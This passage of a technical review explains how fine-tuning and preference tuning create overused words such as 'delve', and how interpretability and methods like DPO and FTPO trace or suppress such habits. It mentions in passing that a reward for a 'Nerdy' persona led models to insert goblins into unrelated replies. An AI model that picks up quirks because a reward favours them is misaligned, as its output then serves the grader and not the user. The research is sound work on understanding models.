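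The vocabulary changed too. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama used "palpable" at 47 times the human rate and "camaraderie" at 24 times. Neither word was among the ten that its base version overused most, which included "bananas" and "paperback". The base models' lists look largely accidental. "Deborah" topped the smaller base model's list, mainly because one text repeated the name 308 times.

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that tuning introduced the bias in word choice, and that the pretraining texts alone can't account for it. They can't say which part of tuning was responsible, because Meta and OpenAI don't document the process in enough detail. They also had no base version of GPT-4o to compare, although that model had the strongest habits and used "tapestry" in 23% of its outputs.

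*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to human style overall in English. It also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when it simply continued a text, did very well at a temperature of 1 and very badly at 0. Anyone comparing two training stages therefore needs to use the same temperature for both, or they may mistake an effect of sampling for an effect of training.

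Tuning can also reduce a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 used four em dashes in 8,186 words, while the tuned version used none in 9,241. This is weak evidence, because if both versions used dashes equally often, all four would fall in the base version's text about 5% of the time. But it fits the idea that whether tuning strengthens or weakens a habit depends on what the examples and judgements favour.

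### The search for the source of "delve"

"Delve" is harder to explain than "goblin", because no single personality or reward is an obvious cause. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024, then set aside those whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron". When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote abstracts, it overused 21 of the top 50 unexplained words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

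ChatGPT used the 21 words far more often than research abstracts, news texts or Wikipedia did, so it probably wasn't just matching its pretraining data. Juzek and Ward couldn't rule that out, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" is common in the varieties of English spoken by the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, such as Nigerian English. They found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any national variety, though most of their samples contained only about a million words.

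They then measured how surprising two versions of Llama 2 found the abstracts, using average entropy per word. A lower value means that the text was closer to what the model would expect:

| Abstracts | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

Human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. The two versions have the same architecture, so the difference is probably due to tuning. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in grammar and structure as well as vocabulary, so we can't tell from this test whether "delve" and the other focal words caused the difference.

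In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) counted words directly. They had the base and tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's output to 124.9 in the tuned model's, a 29-fold increase. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice in about two million words.

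The method picks up some words by accident, such as "radar", which the tuned model repeated from abstracts about radar. But the words that tuning promoted generally also distinguish a model's writing from a person's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

Juzek and Ward attribute the increase mainly to preference tuning because, they argue, no other difference between the two Llama versions, including SFT, is known to cause overuse. That argument now looks weak. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin contrast became more frequent after SFT, and OpenAI found goblins in its SFT data. Comparing only the base and finished models can't show whether SFT or preference tuning introduced a habit.

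### Do raters like these words?

If preference tuning is the cause, people who compare two answers should tend to choose the one with more of the overused words. Juzek and Ward's first test of this, in 2024, was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose one abstract from each pair written by ChatGPT, where one had at least three of the 21 words and the other had none. The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

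Participants' preference against "delve" was clearer when the word appeared in the first sentence. Some may already have known it as a sign of a chatbot. The researchers had also made ChatGPT insert the words, which could make an abstract worse. For example, "surpasses" makes little sense in a summary of a study that didn't compare anything.

In their 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward avoided forcing the words into the text. They had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and removed any that contained one of the 21 notorious words. They scored each remaining version by counting the words that the tuned model used more than the base model, giving extra weight to those with the largest increases. They then chose 30 pairs, each made up of a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract, similar in length.

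The 400 people recruited for this experiment came from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. Nearly half failed an attention check or another quality test. The rest chose the high-scoring version in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that accounts for this, but the result they report from it tests whether the share choosing the high-scoring version differs from zero, when it should test for a difference from 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If raters had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur about 13% of the time.

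The average also hides a difference between pairs. Participants chose the high-scoring version 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced" and only 46.6% when it did. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact, so it needs a separate test. If the difference is confirmed, raters may reward an overused word until they learn to recognise it, then start to penalise it. That would help explain why well-known overused words fade between model versions while less familiar ones appear.

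A preference this slight could still matter, because training can magnify it. In a common form of preference tuning, the ideal result for two responses *A* and *B* to the same prompt is

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref and π* are a response's probabilities before and after this training. The reward *r* reflects the raters' choices, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If raters choose *A* 52.4% of the time, the usual model of such choices gives a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1. Training would then multiply *A*'s probability relative to *B*'s by about 2.6 if *β* is 0.1, and by nearly 7 if *β* is 0.05.

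Real training only approximates this result, and each pair differed by several words, so the calculation can't predict how much more often a model will use any one word. But it does show that a preference too small for a rater to notice could produce a habit that is obvious to readers.

Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who don't have time to judge the content may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Their experiments didn't test this. Testing it would require varying how much time raters have, or how well they know the subject, and checking whether their preference for those words changes.

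### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favour text simply because it is familiar. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this preference for familiar text helps explain why tuned models give less varied answers, for example by telling the same coffee joke five times in a row.

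To test this, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. As a measure of familiarity, they took the probability that a base model gives a response, and they modelled the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon$$

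where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r*_true its real merit and *ε* noise. A positive *α* means that more familiar responses get higher ratings at equal merit. *Verbalized Sampling* gives estimates of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

The effect is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not be pure bias. The pairs are matched only on correctness, so a more typical response may also be clearer or better organised, in which case a rater would be right to call it more helpful.

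Putting this reward into the formula for ideal preference tuning gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several responses have equal merit, training raises each one's probability to the power *γ* and rescales the results, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose three equally good responses differ only in a verb, and the base model gives "look at" a probability of 0.60, "explore" 0.39 and "delve into" 0.01. With *γ* at 2, these become about 0.70, 0.30 and 0.0002.

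So this bias would make "delve" about 50 times rarer. It can explain why a model settles on one stock joke or opening, because those were already likely, but it can't easily explain a word like "underscore", which the base Llama hardly used and the tuned version used constantly, unless the base model already favoured the word in the contexts where it appears. A more specific preference, like the Nerdy reward's preference for creatures, is a better candidate for words that start out rare.

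Tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can raise or lower variety to bring it closer to that of the target data, depending on the model and the dataset. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the raters' taste for familiar text enters through preference data, but it means "tuning" is too broad a name for the cause.

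Their own remedy changes the prompt rather than the training. They ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. This suggests that a tuned model retains much of its earlier variety. It only weakly supports their account of the cause, since any prompt that asks for many answers might have a similar effect. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found their prompt about as good as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

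### Estimating the effect of single training examples

OpenAI searched its SFT data for the words "goblin" and "gremlin", which finds examples that contain the habit. Data attribution looks for the examples that affected it. The method estimates how much each training example raised or lowered the probability of a particular output. For a training example *z* and an output *y*, the ideal measure is

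$$I(z,y) = \log p_{\text{with }z}(y) - \log p_{\text{without }z}(y)$$

Measuring this directly would mean training the model again without *z*, and then again for every other example, which is far too expensive. A common shortcut uses the gradients from training. A gradient is a list of the directions in which to change the weights so as to make a given text more probable. If the change that makes *z* more probable also makes *y* more probable, training on *z* probably contributed to *y*. With copies of the model saved at several points *t* in training, the estimate is

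$$\hat I(z,y) = \sum_t \eta_t \,\nabla \log p_t(z)\cdot\nabla \log p_t(y)$$

where *η* is the size of the training step and ∇ marks a gradient. The dot product is large and positive when the two sets of changes agree.

In the goblin case, *y* could be the word "goblin" in a reply about cameras. The highest-scoring examples might include some that a word search would miss, such as a whimsical answer that compares a software bug to a troll. They might also exclude many that contain "goblin", such as summaries of fantasy novels, because the model learns little about cameras from those. A filter based on these scores could remove the examples that contribute to the habit and keep those that mention goblins for good reason.

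The estimates are least reliable for the habits developers most want to explain. A memorised fact may depend on a few documents, but a habit such as the stock contrast may depend slightly on each of a great many examples. If so, each example's effect is small compared with the error in the estimate, and removing the hundred examples with the highest estimates may change nothing. The shortcut also assumes that examples act separately, but a thousand similar examples can largely replace one another.

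Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder because the model trains on its own responses, and the score determines whether a response becomes more or less likely. An attribution method that looked only at the text could flag a response that mentions a goblin but miss that the Nerdy reward was why the model learned from it, so the method would have to trace the score too. Attribution also requires the training data, the weights and preferably copies of the model saved during training. For most commercial models, only the developer has these.

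A developer with that access can test the estimates by retraining two small models, one without the highest-scoring examples and one without the same number of randomly chosen examples. If the habit is about equally common in both, the method has failed to find the cause, however plausible its list of examples looks.

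## What happens inside the model when a habit is suppressed

Researchers can use data attribution to look for a habit's cause in the training examples. With access to the finished model, they can also look in its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. They find the parts of the model that raise the score of a wording, then check what happens to those parts when a developer suppresses the habit. Most such experiments concern looping or toxic language, so they provide only indirect evidence about stylistic tics.

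### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a model adds to the list of numbers it receives. If *h*_ℓ is the list that enters layer ℓ, the list that leaves it is

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + \sum_n m_n v_n$$

The term *a*_ℓ comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The sum comes from neurons. Each neuron *n* has a fixed output list *v*ₙ, and its activation *m*ₙ sets how much of that output it adds. The activation depends on how closely the current list matches the neuron's trigger list *k*ₙ:

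$$m_n = \sigma(k_n \cdot h)$$

The function *σ* keeps large positive values and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. Newer models use a slightly more complicated formula. After the last layer, the model rescales the running total to get *h*, which it uses to compute its logits.

Because the contributions add up, researchers often treat a property of the text as a direction, a list *d* of the same length as *h*. They can find one by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns *d* and a constant *b* from labelled examples:

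$$P(\text{property}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d\cdot h+b)}}$$

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe for idle contrasts might instead have learned to recognise promotional copy, where such contrasts are common.

To test whether the model uses a component or direction, a researcher has to intervene on it. In ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero or replaces it with the output from an unrelated text. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction *d* to the activation *h*, giving *h* + *λd*, with a negative *λ* to suppress the property. Steering after the last layer changes each token's logit by *λ*(*w*ᵢ · *d*), apart from the effect of rescaling, so it is close to adding a fixed bias to each token's logit. Steering at an earlier layer can have different effects in different contexts because later layers process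 the change.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a sum of features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so only a few of the strengths *f*ᵢ are above zero for any token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known example in which Anthropic researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. The model then mentioned the bridge in response to all sorts of prompts, much as OpenAI's models mentioned goblins.

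### What sustains a loop

Researchers have studied looping more closely at this level than any other repetition problem. One likely contributor is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines by its copying behaviour. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat", a second "The cat" makes "sat on the mat" more likely. This helps a model reuse names and follow examples, but each copied token also extends the match with the earlier text, which can keep a loop going.

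Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active during loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small open models. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with the average over the next 30:

$$\Delta_n = \bar m_n^{\text{loop}} - \bar m_n^{\text{before}}$$

Only a few neurons had a very large difference. Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new looping texts per model and set those neurons to zero from the point where each text began to repeat. This stopped the loop in up to 25% of texts, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, changed little, which suggests that the models kept their general ability to predict text.

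Adding 1.0 to the same neurons' activations caused loops in texts that weren't looping. Typically, the model finished its sentence and then began copying what it had written before the intervention. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some looping may be a general response to disturbance.

Most loops survived the ablation, and Hiraoka and Inui estimate that the neurons account for about 30% of looping. Induction heads are an obvious candidate for the other 70%, although the neurons and the heads clustered in similar layers only in Gemma-2B, not in the Pythia and Llama models. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that places repetition neurons downstream of induction heads, where they amplify the copying signal. It also reports that Mahaut and Franzon found two separate mechanisms behind repetition. If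 so, disabling one would leave the loops that the other sustains.

Yao and colleagues looked for SAE features instead of neurons. They amplified features one at a time in three models and kept those that pushed a repetition score to at least 0.4. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more of the text consists of repeated words. The table shows the average scores on questions that ask for lists, which are especially prone to repetition:

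| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The increases are partly a result of selection, because Yao and colleagues chose features that had this effect. The decreases are better evidence that the models use these features when they repeat themselves. On everyday questions, where there was less repetition to begin with, switching off the features in these layers changed the scores by at most 0.02.

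The perplexity results are mixed, although Yao and colleagues say the method doesn't harm the models' performance. Compared with always choosing the most likely token, the method raised perplexity in five of nine combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in four. On list questions, perplexity rose from 8.53 to 17.23 for Gemma and fell from 16.72 to 10.39 for Llama. Looping text is very predictable, so an increase may only mean that the loops stopped. A more direct worry is that the features found most consistently also respond to names, times and mathematics, so a developer who switched them off would need to check whether the model could still handle dates and sums.

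The practical gain can also be small. In one comparison on the list questions, Yao and colleagues switched features off and got a repetition score of 0.13, almost the same as the 0.14 from sampling at random from Gemma's most likely tokens.

These experiments locate a cause in the finished model, while other researchers look for one in the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes one account in which repetition in the data produces repetition in the output, and another in which the trained network's copying circuits produce it. The accounts are compatible because the data also shape those circuits. A study cited in that paper found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form.

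### From loops to habits across conversations

Induction heads can't explain a phrase that appears once in each of many conversations, because the text contains no earlier copy for them to repeat. Something else in the weights must make the first use likely. Copying could still contribute to later uses in a long reply, just as one inserted "wait" can make others more likely.

Loops and recycled phrases can occur separately, even within one text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) checked steered text with a detector for adjacent repeated words and a measure of vocabulary diversity. At one steering strength, the detector flagged nothing, although diversity had fallen to 35% of normal and five-word phrases kept recurring. At another, diversity was 95% of normal, but the detector flagged 30.6% of outputs. A researcher who switched off a feature and checked only for loops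 could miss recycled phrases.

Hiraoka and Inui's method is easier to transfer to verbal habits than the neurons they found. They compared activations before and during a loop. A researcher could instead compare average activations at points where a model starts a needless contrast with those at similar points where it doesn't. The difference would give a direction to test by steering. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, come from a similar subtraction.

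If the second group contained no contrasts, the direction might represent contrast in general, and subtracting it would remove useful corrections too. Comparing idle contrasts with useful ones would come closer to isolating the habit a developer wants to change.

### Toxic neurons before and after DPO

Switching off a component suppresses a habit only while the component stays off. Further training changes the model's weights, so it might remove the mechanism that produces the habit. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does so for toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019.

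They first trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe reached 94% accuracy on comments held back for validation. They then found the 128 neurons whose outputs were closest in direction to the probe. Multiplying a neuron's output by the vocabulary lists *w*ᵢ shows which tokens it promotes. Many of these neurons promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

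Next, Lee and colleagues used DPO to train the model on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations. They compared the result with simply subtracting a toxic direction near the end of the original model's computation. The prompts were 1,199 text openings chosen to provoke toxic language, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1. Lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
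| Original model | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract one toxic neuron's output | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Steering removed much of the toxicity, but DPO removed slightly more with about the same increase in perplexity. DPO barely changed the weights. The toxic neurons' trigger and output lists stayed almost the same, but those neurons became less active.

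Lee and colleagues explain this as a bypass. Many small changes in earlier layers shift *h* away from the region that triggers the toxic neurons. Suppose a neuron's match *k* · *h* is 2, which gives an activation of about 1.95 in this model, and the shift lowers the match to −1. The activation then falls to about −0.16, and the neuron's promotion of swear words almost disappears, although the neuron itself has not changed.

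Traces of the old behaviour also remained in the token probabilities. After "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After DPO the most likely word was "work", but the swear word was still third. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity back by making a few of the neurons that promote it easier to trigger.

Using DPO against a verbal habit might therefore also leave the components that promote the wording in the weights. FTPO changes the weights too, so it may have the same result. Lee and colleagues suspect that the bypass comes from a part of preference tuning that keeps the new model close to the old one. If so, a method without that restraint might make larger and more localised changes.

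### How much the toxic neurons explain

The bypass account rests partly on the toxic neurons becoming less active, but that doesn't show how much their lower activity contributed to the fall in toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four models, including GPT2-medium. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, also co-wrote this one.

They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run or model into another. They left the original model's weights alone but set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explain the effect of DPO, patching those neurons should reproduce most of it. Yang and colleagues doubled the earlier number of neurons to 256 and obtained these toxicity scores:

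| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The toxic neurons account for under a quarter of the effect even in the model Lee and colleagues studied, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Patching with averages may understate their contribution somewhat, because real activations vary with context, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

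Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changes the activity of neurons throughout the network. After training, just over half of the neurons push *h* less towards toxicity and the rest push it more, leaving a net reduction. The changes that reduce toxicity either weaken neurons that point towards it or strengthen neurons that point away from it.

Patching all the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity brought the toxicity score to 0.139 in GPT2-medium and 0.138 in Mistral, below the scores after DPO. In Llama and Gemma, the scores were 0.278 and 0.260, slightly above those after DPO. This confirms that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't locate a mechanism, because the patched set contains about 239,000 neurons in Llama alone and the researchers selected them because their changes reduced toxicity.

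In a stronger test, Yang and colleagues imitated the pattern without using any activations from the DPO model. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, each in the direction that should reduce toxicity. In Llama, this lowered the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, although the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped slightly less with the real text.

The two studies disagree about how DPO suppresses toxicity but agree that it leaves the capacity for it in place. Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities as thinly masked, because small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back. The dispute matters most to a developer choosing what to edit. If a verbal habit is spread as widely across the network, deleting the few neurons that most obviously promote "delve" may achieve little.

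Toxicity may be easier to trace than most verbal habits because it has a distinctive vocabulary. A contrast such as "not X, but Y" consists mostly of common words that the model needs elsewhere, so looking up which tokens a neuron promotes would reveal much less.

### When other layers compensate

When researchers ablate a component, or switch it off, to test whether it causes a habit, the rest of the model may respond to the change and complicate the test. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such a response in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how the later layers' contributions to the original answer changed.

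When the researchers did this to a layer that supported the answer, a later attention layer often began to support it more strongly. Some later groups of neurons that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

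This kind of self-repair differs from substitute wording because other components restore the same token's score at the same step. A logit bias can't trigger self-repair within a step because it is applied after the last layer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect across several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

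$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct token's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before computing logits, the model divides *h* by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes *h* smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains, including other support for the same token. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

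Layers also counteract one another when none has been disabled. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to *h* in seven families of open models. In five, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. This pattern developed during pretraining. The researchers suggest that it helps explain why steering often requires extreme amplification, since the next layer may cancel part of the change. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, which is another reason to be careful about applying results from GPT2-medium to newer models.

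Self-repair can lead a researcher to underestimate how much a component contributes to a verbal habit. Suppose a single component adds the 1.65 to the logit of "not" that, in the earlier example, raised the share of replies containing a contrast from 18% to 64%. If a researcher ablates the component and the model restores 70% of the lost logit, the share falls only to 47%. The researcher would infer from this drop that the component caused well under half of the increase, when it caused all of it. The 70% figure comes from tests of factual recall and could be quite different for a stylistic habit.

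The same problem affects the estimates for repetition neurons and toxic neurons, because later layers could respond to those interventions too. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is unimportant. A large effect is better evidence that the model depends on it, though the ablation may also have damaged something more general.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the component that normally produces it or to the ones that compensate when that component is ablated. A developer who wants to remove a habit has to consider both. Measuring each component's direct effect before and after the ablation would show which ones compensated, but removing those too would put more of the model's other abilities at risk.

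### Little work on style

Little published work seems to trace an overused phrase to particular components of a model. The nearest studies examine literary style and personality, which are broader than a specific habit such as beginning too many sentences with a needless denial. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) claims that sparse internal features control literary style and that researchers can steer it through them. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses SAE features to steer personality.

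Recent work on overused wording mostly measures outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that banning the name "Elara" made "Hemlock" more common, and predicts that banning "shimmer" would do the same for "glimmer". The prediction is untested, but it suggests an experiment inside the model. A researcher could find a feature that is active just before "shimmer", switch it off and count both words. If both became rarer, the feature would probably contribute to a broader tendency to use that kind of image. If "glimmer" became more common, switching off the feature would have done little more than a token ban. If neither changed, self-repair might have hidden the feature's role, so the researcher would have to check whether later layers had restored the scores.

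## Training the model to avoid listed phrases

A developer can train a model to stop writing "shimmer" without knowing which components produce it. In trained-in suppression, the developer changes the weights so that the model gives listed wording a low probability from the start. Nothing has to scan the text during generation, so the model writes at its normal speed, whereas the Antislop sampler slowed a server by at least 69%. Because the suppression is in the weights, it also works for people who download the model and run it themselves.

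The method requires access to the weights, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* points out that the developer has to repeat the training for every new model version. The training also has to lower the probability of some of the model's most likely tokens, and a change large enough to do that can damage the rest of the model's writing.

### Unlikelihood training

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. In ordinary training on text, the loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and it doesn't single out any token to avoid. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term that does. If *x* is the token that came next and *C* is a set of unwanted tokens, the loss at that position is

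$$L = -\log p(x) - \lambda\sum_{c \in C}\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

The second term shrinks as the probabilities of the unwanted tokens approach zero, and *λ* sets how much that term counts.

Welleck and colleagues wanted to prevent looping, so *C* contained the words already in the text, except the correct next word. In a second stage, they had the model write its own continuations and penalised the words in any repeated four-word sequence. When the original model always took the most likely next word, 44.2% of its four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The two stages together lowered the model's rate to 5.8%, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's in 82% of comparisons.

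A developer could fill *C* with tokens from a blocklist instead. But this penalty lowers an unwanted token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so a token at 0.9 gets 90 times the correction of one at 0.01. A stock contrast with a 1% chance of starting at any given point would get very little correction. And when the model trains on its own continuations, the penalty doesn't specify what to write instead, so the freed probability goes mostly to tokens that were already likely, as it does under a ban.

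### How FTPO works

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the training method that Paech and colleagues developed to replace their sampler, specifies which tokens the model should prefer over those that begin a listed phrase. It trains the model only at the point where such a phrase would begin. Each time the sampler goes back to remove a phrase, it supplies a training example consisting of that point and the other tokens that could follow.

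In an example from Paech and colleagues, the text breaks off at "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", all plausible continuations according to the model's own predictions. For gemma-3-12b, they discarded examples with fewer than four alternatives. They also removed some examples for the most common phrases so that a few phrases would not dominate the training.

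The first part of the FTPO loss compares each chosen token *c* with the rejected token *r*. If *z* is a token's logit, the gap between them is Δ_c = z_c − z_r, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \ln\big(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The clamp keeps the weight *w*_c between 0 and 1. The margin *m* is the lead each alternative should have, and Paech and colleagues set it to 2.

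Suppose "Elara" starts with a logit of 5 and "Nadia" with 3. The gap is −2, so "Nadia" has full weight and a penalty of about 4.0. Once "Nadia" leads by 1, the penalty is 1.3 and the weight is one half, which shifts the training towards alternatives that are further behind. At a lead of 2, the weight is zero and this part of the loss no longer widens the gap. "Nadia" is then 7.4 times as likely as "Elara". If all four alternative names have reached that lead, "Elara" has at most about a 3% chance of appearing.

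The other two parts limit how far the logits can move from their original values, *z*ʳᵉᶠ. The first covers the set *T*, which contains the chosen and rejected tokens:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\big(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\;0\big)^2$$

These tokens can move freely by up to *τ*, which is 0.5, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The second covers the set *N*, which is the rest of the vocabulary, and gives those tokens no free movement:

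$$L_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

The total is

$$L_{\text{FTPO}} = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other}}$$

with *λ*₁ at 0.05 and *λ*₂ at 0.4, so the restraint on unrelated tokens is much stronger.

Paech and colleagues penalise changes in logits rather than changes in probabilities. Lowering the logit of "Elara" automatically raises the probability of every other token. A penalty on changes in probability would also apply to that rise, and would push unrelated logits to compensate.

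They also tested what happens when they weaken or strengthen these safeguards. The unmodified gemma-3-12b scored 67.8 for writing quality, and the last two columns show the average change in logits:

| FTPO setting | Listed patterns suppressed | Writing quality | Rejected token | Chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 | +1.2 |
| Margin of 16, so training rarely switches off | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 | +1.5 |
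| No limit on chosen and rejected tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 | −2.9 |
| That limit eight times as strong | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 | +1.2 |

At the default setting, FTPO has roughly the same effect as a logit bias of −4, but only in contexts like those where the phrase tends to begin. Stronger training removes more of the listed phrases but ruins the prose. With a margin of 16, the model repeated single words, the fault that Welleck and colleagues tried to fix. FTPO can also help with that fault. Liquid AI, which builds language models, has adapted it to reduce looping by training at the token that begins a loop.

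### FTPO compared with DPO

DPO can train on the same examples, using one chosen token at a time. For a single token, its loss simplifies to

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \ln\big(1+e^{-\beta(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})}\big)$$

where Δ_ref is the gap before training and *β* is the setting that holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Only the gap matters in this formula, so the loss doesn't directly restrain the other tokens, and it never quite reaches zero. Take "Nadia" again, which starts 2 points behind "Elara". When it is 2 points ahead, FTPO stops widening the gap. DPO with *β* at 0.1 is still pushing at 80% of its initial strength.

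Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with both methods on the same examples. Language models graded the writing. The long stories ran to about 30,000 tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method and list size | Suppressed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
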